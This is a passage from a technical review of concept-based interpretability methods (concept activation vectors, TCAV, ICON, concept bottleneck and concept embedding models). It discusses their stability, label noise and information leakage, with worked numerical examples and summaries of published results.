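They varied N from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 CAVs at each value, each on a fresh draw from a pool of 1,000 images or, for text, 50,000 samples. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The image experiments used ImageNet classifiers and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For tabular data, they trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used a film review classifier and a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For combined images and text, they used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

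Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the CAVs fell approximately as 1/N in all these settings. Their fitted curves support this better for some estimators than for others. They fitted the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more random examples do not remove, and exact 1/N decay would make b zero. The table applies their fitted values to one layer of ResNet-50, an image network:

| Estimator | How it finds the concept | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Computing time |
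|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fits the probability that an example shows the concept | 0.87 | 0.13 | Grows in proportion to N |
| Support vector machine | Looks for the boundary with the widest gap, with a penalty for examples inside the gap | 0.79 | 0.50 | Grows in proportion to N |
| Difference of means | Subtracts one average from the other | 0.73 | 0.03 | Grows in proportion to N, but is far lower |
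| Concept activation regions | Fits a curved boundary | 0.35 | 0.03 | Grows with the square of N |

If the variance decayed exactly as 1/N, it would fall by a factor of 30 between the two columns. It falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the support vector machine. The poor result for the support vector machine matters because the original TCAV software uses it by default. The support vector machine's weights depend mainly on the examples near the boundary, so most of the added random images may have little effect. The software also fits it with a randomised procedure, which could add variation.

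If the vectors have length 1, the average cosine similarity between two runs is 1 minus the variance in the table. Wenkmann and Garreau's definition doesn't require length 1, but these values are compatible with it. If the vectors do have that length, two runs with 300 random images would have an average similarity of 0.97 with the difference of means, 0.87 with logistic regression and 0.50 with the support vector machine. The values for concept activation regions are not directly comparable with the others, because their vectors are in a different, transformed space.

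Some estimators with different names give the same concept direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a pattern-based CAV, the kind that Pahde and colleagues recommend for guarding against unrelated signals, equals the difference of means when the labels are just "concept" and "not concept". The more recent FastCAV gives a shorter vector in the same direction. Ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on large weights, also approaches this direction if the concept and non-concept sets are the same size and the penalty is strong. Vectors in the same direction give the same TCAV score whatever their length, so matching scores from a pattern-based CAV and FastCAV are not independent evidence for a result.

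The results for the difference of means also apply to pattern-based CAVs, although Wenkmann and Garreau did not test those separately. They cite a measured speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression, and on the income data the difference of means had the lowest variance for any given computing time. These results don't show that the difference of means finds the right direction, since a procedure that always returned the same arbitrary vector would have no variance.

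On the income data, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the variance. The layer and the scaling of the activations changed it considerably, while the starting values of the fit had little effect. Using more concept examples also made the CAV more stable for every kind of data, though Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

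The TCAV score can vary between runs even when the CAV barely changes. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses its sign.

For example, 60 of 100 zebra images might have a positive sensitivity in every run and 20 a negative one. The other 20 have sensitivities near zero, which are either all positive or all negative in a given run, with equal probability. Each run then gives a score of either 0.6 or 0.8, so the standard deviation across runs is 0.1. A larger N doesn't reduce it as long as the two outcomes stay equally likely. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√10, or about 0.03.

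Real borderline images may not flip together. If the 20 images flipped independently, their changes would largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of a single run would be only 0.02. Images flip together when their gradients point in nearly the same direction. In the extreme case, the part of the network above the layer is just a weighted sum, so every image has the same gradient and the score can only be 0 or 1.

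Wenkmann and Garreau offer this explanation as an intuition, not a theorem. The sign of an image's sensitivity keeps changing between runs, however many random images are used, only if the sensitivity is exactly zero for the CAV that the runs approach. In the two-neuron example, zebra image D's sensitivity for that CAV is close to zero but not exactly zero. Its sensitivity is negative in about 25% of draws with 20 random images, about 7% with 200, and only a few per million with 2,000. If the image's second activation were 2 instead of 1.9, the sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative with any number of random images. So even if the variance plateaus between 10 and 300 random examples, it may eventually fall with more.

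The height of the plateau also varies widely between settings. For the ResNet-50 layer in the table, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of about 0.04 with logistic regression, 0.06 with the support vector machine and 0.02 with the difference of means. These errors are minor for most purposes. On the income data, the support vector machine leaves a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31, so a single run could easily make a helpful concept look harmful. In one layer of the film review classifier, the standard deviation is 0.15 with logistic regression and almost zero with the difference of means.

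Wenkmann and Garreau recommend that anyone who needs a stable direction, for example to steer a model or remove a bias, use the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. When they tested this by splitting 2,000 random images into different numbers of sets, the variance of the average fell in proportion to the number of runs. Twice as many runs took about 1.5 times as long.

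An average score can hide why the runs disagree. In the example with 100 zebras, the average approaches 0.7, a score that no single run gives. Also reporting that the sensitivity changes sign between runs for 20% of the images would be more informative, as would showing the sensitivities themselves, which settle as N grows.

### Different answers from different layers

Repeating the runs cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied several such mistakes, partly with a synthetic dataset called Elements. Its images contain coloured and textured shapes, and the rules for each class are known, so researchers can compare an explanation with the right answer.

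Each CAV belongs to a single layer, but the analyst usually wants to know about the whole model. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ from these layers have the same effect on the model only if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for the activations a of every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with every step of v₁, which is very unlikely in an ordinary network. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they used optimisation to find the best v₂ and still found a mismatch. The usual CAVs matched less well than this v₂ but better than random ones.

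As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other, even when the concept classifiers are accurate. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers for the shape concepts were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard at a late layer, but earlier layers were not sensitive to it.

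To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues count the layers whose TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so on average about 92% and 93% of layers were on the majority side. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An analyst who tests a single layer will usually get the majority result, but can't tell from that layer alone whether it is in the minority.

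### Directions that mix concepts or places

A CAV can also represent more than the concept in its label. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements that differed only in how strongly red was associated with triangles. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as each was to itself. Colours that exclude each other tended to have opposed CAVs, so the direction for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

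This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. "Red" also had a high score in the network trained with triangles as the only red shapes. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network is unlikely to rely on red, given that it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Their conclusion is plausible but slightly too strong. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise the class, but red could still add a little to the class score, and TCAV counts even small additions.

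A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the images used to fit it. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, a layer's activations form a grid with a vector of numbers at each position. The analyst can arrange the CAV's entries in the same grid and compute the length of the vector at each position, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm. When the concept images showed red objects only on the left, the CAV had almost no weight on the right, so the right side could hardly affect the TCAV score. When the images showed the concept in many positions, the spatial norms were even on average, although single CAVs could still have more weight in one region.

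Such a CAV is useful if the analyst creates it deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left gave high scores, while one for stripes on the right often gave scores no different from chance. The difference correctly showed that the network's response depends on position.

The choice of comparison images can also change the meaning of a CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for 12 clinical signs with 70 images per concept and 30 draws of random images. The classifiers for the signs were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, still well below the 80–90% for simple features such as a ruler in the picture. More random draws would not have helped, because averaging vectors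 that barely detect a sign makes the result steadier but not a good detector. Unlike random images, the better comparison images need labels.

### Separating correlated concepts

The usual way to fit CAVs handles one concept at a time, so it cannot separate the contributions of concepts that occur together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose analysing all the concepts jointly. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the class.

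First, ICON finds the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the concept and class labels that vary together most strongly. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder until a new pair adds less than 1%. Then, for each pair, it ranks the labels by weight and credits each one only with the variance that higher-ranked labels have not already explained. Finally, it adds up the credits for each concept to get that concept's share. The shares at a layer, including a separate one for the variance that no label explains, sum to 1.

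Suppose that "ruler" alone explains 50% of the variance in one such component, "pen mark" alone explains 30%, and both together explain 52%. If "ruler" has the larger weight, it gets 50% and "pen mark" gets 2%. If "pen mark" had the larger weight, it would get 30% and "ruler" would get 22%. The data cannot determine which concept should get the 28% they share, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a convention for reducing false alarms. When the network uses a concept, the rule can credit a stronger correlate instead, including the class itself.

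The first test of ICON used synthetic images and a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no causal influence on the image. It compared ICON's results with the true shares of variance across 90 networks, on a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives at each. At the output score, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because ICON estimates shares of variance directly and CAVs do not.

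This objection applies less to another result from the same experiment. Rane and colleagues compared the importance scores of some irrelevant concepts at different strengths of correlation with relevant ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the scores grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, which are classifiers that predict one concept from the activations, and by a factor of at most 1.2 for ICON.

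For the skin cancer test, Rane and colleagues used real photographs, inserted a picture of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained one network on each version. Across these networks, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then took the network trained without lens images and tested it on images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The lens's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers with ICON but reached 12% with linear probes.

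In a similar test, they added a timestamp that no network had seen in training and placed it mostly in images with the lens. If a network had learned to rely on the lens, the timestamp should have no importance of its own. With classifier-based CAVs, the timestamp's share varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets. With the difference of means, it stayed at about 9%, more than the 5.6% that an equal division among the 18 variables would give. So the most repeatable estimator gave nearly the same wrong result each time. A network may respond to an object it has never seen, for instance because the object resembles something familiar, but this would not explain why the CAV scores changed with the test set while the network stayed the same.

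The truth is unknown for brain scans, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's findings by retraining the network. The original network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy and appeared to rely mainly on their sex. When retrained on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, it reached 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop fits the explanation, although having fewer scans to learn from could also have lowered accuracy.

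A second network estimated people's age from their scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to true age and less than 1% to the few other concepts that registered, leaving about 22% unexplained. Linear probes also ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highly. Rane and colleagues took eight leading concepts from the two methods and tested whether the network's output still depended on them once age was accounted for. It depended on only the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

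ICON assumes that concepts have a linear effect on the activations. Its unexplained share combines missing concepts with nonlinear effects, and the method cannot separate the two. It also needs more labels than TCAV, because every image needs a label for the class and for every concept. Its error levelled off at about 250 images in the synthetic test, which for 30 concepts means 7,500 concept labels.

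### Checks to run, in order

The early checks take little effort, and a concept that fails one is not worth testing further until the analyst fixes the problem.

1. **Held-out accuracy.** Start with the held-out test from the previous section, using equal numbers of concept and comparison images. If the accuracy is close to 50%, try another layer or better comparison images, or drop the concept.
2. **Repeated directions.** Redraw the random images at least ten times, at a small and a large N, and compute the cosine similarity between the CAVs. If it stays low at the larger N, switch to the difference of means or add concept images.
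3. **Repeated scores.** Compare the TCAV scores from these draws with each other and with the scores of CAVs fitted to random images alone. Scores that jump between separate values, or spread just as widely at the larger N, point to borderline images and call for more runs. If the scores do not differ from the random ones, the test has found no influence.
4. **Several layers.** Fit the CAV at other layers too. Scores above the random average at some layers and below it at others do not support a single claim about the whole model.
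5. **Related concepts.** Compare the CAV with those of concepts that often occur with it. Two concepts that should be distinct but have nearly parallel CAVs, like "red" and "triangle" above, need images that show one without the other, or a joint method such as ICON. Opposites such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should have clearly different CAVs, and a high similarity is a warning that neither label fits.
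6. **Position.** In a convolutional network, map the spatial norms. If a concept can appear anywhere but most of the weight lies in one region, collect concept images with more varied positions.
7. **Predictions.** Look for images in which the concept and the class do not go together, such as melanomas without a ruler and harmless moles with one. If the network's errors are no more common on these images than on otherwise similar ones, the claim that it relies on rulers has failed, however well the CAV repeats.

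## Retraining a model to predict through labelled concepts

A CAV that passes every check in the previous section still describes a correlation. Neither the vector nor its TCAV score shows how the network would have classified a zebra if only its stripes had been missing. Koh and colleagues explain that this is because, even if a weighted sum of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter that concept without altering the others.

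A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem because its class predictor receives only concept scores. Anyone can change the score for "striped", recompute the prediction and see the exact effect.

Koh and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of model detect concepts. Linear classifiers fitted to the layers of ordinary networks got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for CBMs. The gap is unsurprising, since concept labels shaped the whole CBM but only the linear classifiers added to the ordinary network. It shows that retraining produces better concept detectors, but not that ordinary networks make no use of the concepts.

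### Three ways to train the two parts

As in the first section, g is the part that turns an image into concept scores, and f is the part that turns those scores into a class. Each training image xᵢ has a class label yᵢ and a list of concept labels cᵢⱼ. A loss L_Y penalises wrong classes and a loss L_C penalises wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

1. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The class predictor first encounters predicted concepts when someone uses the finished model.
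2. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the concept scores that g produces.
3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The number λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors. As λ approaches 0, the result is an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues picked the λ with the best class accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. Even at 0.01, the bird concepts still matter because the formula adds up 112 concept losses, which makes their total contribution 1.12 times the average concept loss.

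The x-ray task is to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its column in the table gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better. In the next column, higher is better.

| Model | X-rays: error in the grade | Birds: species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Ordinary network with an added concept loss | 0.425 | 83.8% |

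On x-rays, the concept bottleneck doesn't make predictions worse, and two of the three schemes do slightly better than the ordinary network. On birds, it lowers accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The model in the last row also learns to predict concepts, but its class prediction doesn't pass through them, so changing a predicted concept has no effect on the class prediction.

Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to assign the grade in the first place, which probably helps. Koh and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which both steps are linear. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, σ_Y² the variance of the noise in the class labels and σ_C² the variance of the noise in the concept labels. With enough training data, the avoidable error of an independent CBM, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

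( (k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² ).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. A CBM benefits when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the class labels, because only the small part f has to learn from the noisier class labels.

### Correcting a concept by hand

In the first section, a zebra CBM gave a photograph 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "hooved" and 0.7 for "has a mane". Suppose f computes

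zebra score = 3 · striped + hooved + mane

horse score = −2 · striped + 2 · hooved + 2 · mane.

The zebra score is 4.2 and the horse score is 1.2, so the answer is "zebra". A user notices that the picture shows a brown horse behind a fence and sets "striped" to 0. The zebra score falls to 1.5 and the horse score rises to 3.0, so the answer changes to "horse". Since the user changed nothing else, the mistake came from the model wrongly predicting "striped".

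Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they had to correct several groups of concepts to get a large gain (one group might be all the wing colours). They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

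Correcting a concept's value can improve a prediction even if the concept doesn't cause the class. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling doesn't cause arthritis but often accompanies it, so a correct value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

The training scheme affects how well corrections work. Corrections helped independent CBMs most. This makes sense because their class predictor learned from true concept labels, which are what corrections supply. Without corrections, independent CBMs did slightly worse on x-rays than the other two schemes, but they did better once all ten concepts were correct. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The concept scores in that model had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when f was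 a simple weighted sum than when it was a small network, although accuracy before corrections was similar. They could not explain why.

In the sequential and joint models for birds, f receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular value means "present". Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores if it was present and to the 5th if it was absent. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species accuracy before any corrections was 77.6%, compared with 80.1% for the joint model that used raw scores.

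No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in these experiments. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The x-ray results suggest that a radiologist and a CBM together might do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say that more careful studies with people are needed to show this.

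### What retraining costs

Labelling is usually the largest burden, because a CBM needs concept labels for the images of the task itself. On x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the images matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. That would be roughly 9,100 x-rays with ten concept labels and a grade each, or about 100,000 labels in total, instead of 36,369 grades. The extra labelling is worthwhile if x-rays are hard to obtain and a radiologist has to look at each one anyway, but not if the hospital already has the graded x-rays. On birds, CBMs did not reduce the number of training images needed by a comparable amount.

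Retraining also takes more computation. A CAV needs only a linear classifier trained on stored activations, while a CBM requires training the image network itself. In the joint scheme, each value of λ the analyst tries requires a separate training run.

A concept bottleneck model is a new model, so it cannot explain why a hospital's existing system misgraded a patient last year. Starting from the existing system's weights would not solve this, because training changes them. Retraining makes sense for someone who is free to replace the old model and wants a replacement that people can inspect and correct.

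### When some of the concept labels are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, switched each concept label in the training data between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability, and changed class labels at random with the same probability. They used CUB, a bird dataset, and AwA2, which has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. Their main results are for independent CBMs.

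On CUB, species accuracy was 74.3% with the original labels, 57.7% at a flip rate of 10% and 23.3% at 30%. These are drops of 16.6 and 51 percentage points, or 22% and 69% in relative terms. Park and colleagues write the point drops as 16.6% and 51%. On AwA2, a flip rate of 30% lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 77.1%, a drop of 9.4 points, or 11% in relative terms. The drop may be smaller partly because AwA2 has about 750 pictures per class, while CUB has only 59.

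Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both kinds of label, while flipping only the class labels did little damage. Park and colleagues attribute this to f, which in their models is a single linear layer and so too simple to memorise wrong class labels.

With 112 concepts, a flip rate of 10% gives each photograph about 11 wrong labels on average, and only about 1 photograph in 130,000 would have none. The errors affect rare concepts most. If 10% of the birds have a certain beak shape, flipping a tenth of the labels leaves 9% of all photographs correctly marked "present" and marks another 9% "present" by mistake. Half of the "present" labels are then wrong, and at a flip rate of 30%, almost four in five are.

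The damage is uneven in practice too. Park and colleagues find that about 23% of the concepts lose more accuracy than average. At a flip rate of 40%, accuracy on this group is 39.6%, against 98.6% on the rest. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model must be leaning towards one answer, probably "absent". For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influence the class score all belong to the vulnerable group.

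Moderate flip rates mostly harm the concept predictor. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept by hand, the model trained at a flip rate of 30% identified 89.4% of the birds, so its class predictor still worked. The model trained at 40% identified only 53.1%, even with every concept corrected.

These experiments probably overstate the danger of labelling errors for bird photographs, but not for X-rays. Each CUB species has about 30 training photographs, which all share one list of concepts. If 10% of the labels were flipped at random, a new majority vote within each species would restore almost every label. X-rays with the same grade can show different signs, so a vote cannot repair their labels. Real mistakes are also less random than the ones in these experiments, although Park and colleagues saw broadly similar losses when they confined the errors to related concepts, such as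 different wing colours.

The training scheme changes what the noise destroys. This table gives the results for CUB. Sequential and independent CBMs have the same concept accuracy because they use the same concept predictor.

| Flip rate | Species accuracy: independent | Species accuracy: sequential | Species accuracy: joint | Concept accuracy: independent and sequential | Concept accuracy: joint |
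|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

Joint training is the best choice on species accuracy alone. In the last row, however, the joint model identifies half of the birds while getting 43% of their concepts wrong, whereas the sequential model gets far more concepts right and identifies almost none. The joint model's concept scores therefore probably carry information about the species beyond the concepts they are named after.

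### Remedies for noisy labels

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for use during training and another for when the model is used. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At a flip rate of 20%, it raised species accuracy on CUB from 50.3% to 54.2%. With the original labels, the gain was slightly larger, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to improve accuracy generally more than it counters noise in particular.

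The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about, those with probabilities closest to 0.5. With ordinary training and a flip rate of 20%, five such corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, and ten raised it to 82.0%. Five and ten random corrections raised it to only 56.2% and 62.1%. The remedy requires someone to examine each image, though Park and colleagues again took the corrections from the dataset. They warn that the method depends on the model's probabilities being realistic, which may not hold when data are scarce.

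Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, use preference-based training, which assumes only that the dataset's labels are better than the model's own guesses, not that they are correct. At each training step, the model draws concept values at random from its predicted probabilities. If a draw differs from the label, training makes the label more probable. If they agree, nothing changes, whereas the usual concept loss adjusts the model after every label.

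Let π be the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. The average size of an update is then 1 − π with the usual loss and (1 − π)² with the preference-based one. Penaloza and colleagues prove that replacing clean labels with wrong ones changes the preference-based update less than the usual one. But the preference-based loss also makes updates for correct labels smaller, because (1 − π)² is never larger than 1 − π, and taking shorter training steps would have the same effect. Relative to correct labels, wrong ones can even have more influence under the preference-based loss. If a correct label has π = 0.9 and a wrong one has π = 0.1, the wrong label has 9 times as much influence as the correct one under the usual loss (0.9 against 0.1) and 81 times as much under the preference-based one (0.81 against 0.01). The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

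In one of these, they used the confidence ratings that CUB's crowdworkers gave with their answers, and flipped 10% of the most confident labels and up to 40% of the least confident. They trained joint CBMs with each loss:

| Training loss | Species accuracy: original labels | Species accuracy: noisy labels | Concept AUC: original labels | Concept AUC: noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 75.3% | 73.3% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
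| Preference-based | 80.0% | 79.3% | 95.2% | 91.3% |

The preference-based model leads by 4.7 points with the original labels and by 6.0 with noisy ones, so noise widens its lead by only 1.3 points. The protection against noise is clearer for the concepts, where noise still lowers AUC, but by 3.9 points instead of 6.1. On this evidence, the method is worth using whether or not the labels are noisy.

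### Concept embedding models and scarce labels

A standard CBM describes each concept by a single number, which leaves little room for anything the concept list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace the number with a vector. For each image and concept, a concept embedding model computes two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The class predictor then receives the mixture

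p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

If the model gives "striped" a probability p of 0.1, a user who knows that the animal has stripes can set p to 1, so that the class predictor receives only v⁺ for that concept. To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues correct each concept with probability 0.25 during training.

Concept embedding models were developed for tasks whose concept list is incomplete. One test uses photographs of celebrities with 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts. These allow only 64 combinations, so even perfect concept predictions would not be enough to distinguish all the classes. In the comparison by Penaloza and colleagues, a standard CBM reached 28.3% on this task and a concept embedding model 35.1%.

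Having few labels for a long list of concepts is a different problem from having a short list. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested the effect of scarce labels by keeping all 112 bird concepts and training with only a fraction of their labels. They also tested a standard CBM with an extra penalty that encourages the network's filters to form groups with similar activations. The table shows species accuracy, with concept accuracy in brackets.

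| Model | All concept labels | 20% of them | 10% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 65.3% (90.8%) | 24.1% (89.6%) | 10.4% (85.5%) |
| Concept embedding model | 68.8% (91.5%) | 60.7% (90.1%) | 59.4% (90.1%) |
| CBM with grouped filters | 68.7% (90.6%) | 63.7% (88.5%) | 63.5% (88.3%) |

The concept embedding model keeps most of its accuracy, while the standard CBM loses nearly all of its own. Huang and colleagues explain the differences by how consistently the filters in a group respond to the same concept. However, each figure comes from a single training run. The CBM with grouped filters (bottom row) still has one number per concept, yet it does better than the concept embedding model when labels are scarce. The standard CBM's loss of accuracy (top row) may therefore have more to do with how it was trained than with any limit on what single concept scores can convey.

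Ten per cent of the labels is also still a lot, about 67,000 of the roughly 671,000 concept labels for the 5,994 training photographs.

The vectors can encode a bird's species as well as the concept they are named for, which makes them a poor guide to how much that concept mattered. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings" and found two clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Inside each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together. In another test, they trained a model on 28 of the 112 concepts and then predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They present both results as signs of meaningful concepts. But in CUB's labels, the species determines every concept, so vectors that encode the species would pass the second test easily.

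### Information leakage

Single concept scores can also hide information about the class. Suppose a joint CBM has to tell horses, zebras and tigers apart, all equally common, and its only concept is "striped". The true concept separates horses from the other two but cannot separate zebras from tigers, so the best possible accuracy is 67%. But the score s can take any value between 0 and 1. Let the class scores be 0 for "horse", 10s − 5 for "zebra" and 40s − 32 for "tiger", and suppose that training has produced these values of s:

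| Animal | True value of "striped" | Score s | Answer | Answer after correcting s to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 0.10 | Horse | Horse |
| Zebra | 1 | 0.85 | Zebra | Tiger |
| Tiger | 1 | 0.95 | Tiger | Tiger |

The model classifies every animal correctly. It also gets every concept right if any score above 0.5 counts as "present", so measuring concept accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 has nothing to do with whether the animal has stripes. Identifying one of three equally common classes takes 1.58 bits of information. Knowing the true concept leaves 0.67 bits unresolved, which the score supplies through leakage. If a user truthfully confirms that the zebra is striped, the model's correct answer becomes wrong.

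Joint training encourages such codes, because any score that helps to identify the class lowers the class loss. In sequential training, g is trained without class labels, but f can still use accidental differences in g's scores, for instance if tigers' stripes are easier to detect. In independent training, f is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn what 0.85 might mean. This fits the results above, where correcting concepts raised the error of the joint x-ray model with a small λ, and independent CBMs responded best to corrections.

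### The dispute over whether leakage matters

Almudévar and colleagues (2026) claim that concept bottleneck models never had a true bottleneck. In the three-animal example, forcing the answer through a score named "striped" ensures that the score contains information about stripes, but the usual training loss doesn't remove other information from it.

Others reply that some leakage is harmless, and even useful when the concept list is incomplete. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the idea of benign leakage to another 2026 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-authored this one. Leakage is benign if the model predicts both concepts and classes well and corrections don't make its answers worse.

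Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal sets two conditions, described here for a hybrid CBM, which has ordinary concept scores and a separate set of unlabelled numbers, z, for everything else. Sufficiency requires z to contain all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the true concepts. If the true concepts don't distinguish zebras from tigers, for example, z has to. Localisation requires information about a labelled concept to stay in that concept's own score, which is meant to prevent double counting. Suppose the concept score in an x-ray CBM misses a bone spur that should add one grade, but z reflects the spur and adds the grade anyway. If a radiologist then corrects the concept, the model counts the spur twice and predicts too high a grade.

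Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, do not guarantee that correcting a concept is harmless. They define the harm of an intervention as the average loss after it minus the average loss before it, with z held fixed. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, but correcting the concept causes arbitrarily large harm. This can happen because the class predictor has learned to combine z with the predicted concept, including its typical errors, so the same z can have a different effect when combined with the corrected concept.

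The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on squared error, which has no upper limit. If the concept is wrong in 1% of cases, the error must rise by about 10,000 in each of them to raise the average by 100. Classification accuracy can't fall without limit, because it can't go below zero. Still, the result means that checking these two conditions alone is not enough to certify a model as safe to correct.

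A user facing a hundred concepts will correct a few and leave the rest. One existing method trains the model to have a low loss after all concepts have been corrected. Verghese and colleagues report that this reduces harm when every concept is corrected but doesn't reliably prevent it when only some are, especially if the concept list is incomplete. They add a penalty for every step at which one more correction increases the loss. In their experiments, combining this penalty with the existing method made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with little change in concept and class accuracy.

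That would fix the case where the model's answer changes from "zebra" to "tiger" when a user confirms that the animal has stripes. It wouldn't necessarily make the model's explanations true. Benign leakage is defined by what happens to the answer after a correction, but most people who read an explanation don't correct anything. They see "striped: 0.85" beside the answer "zebra" and conclude that the model chose zebra because of the stripes. In fact, the stripes only narrowed the answer to two animals, and the model used the exact size of the score to choose between them.

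## Adding a concept layer to a frozen model without new human labels

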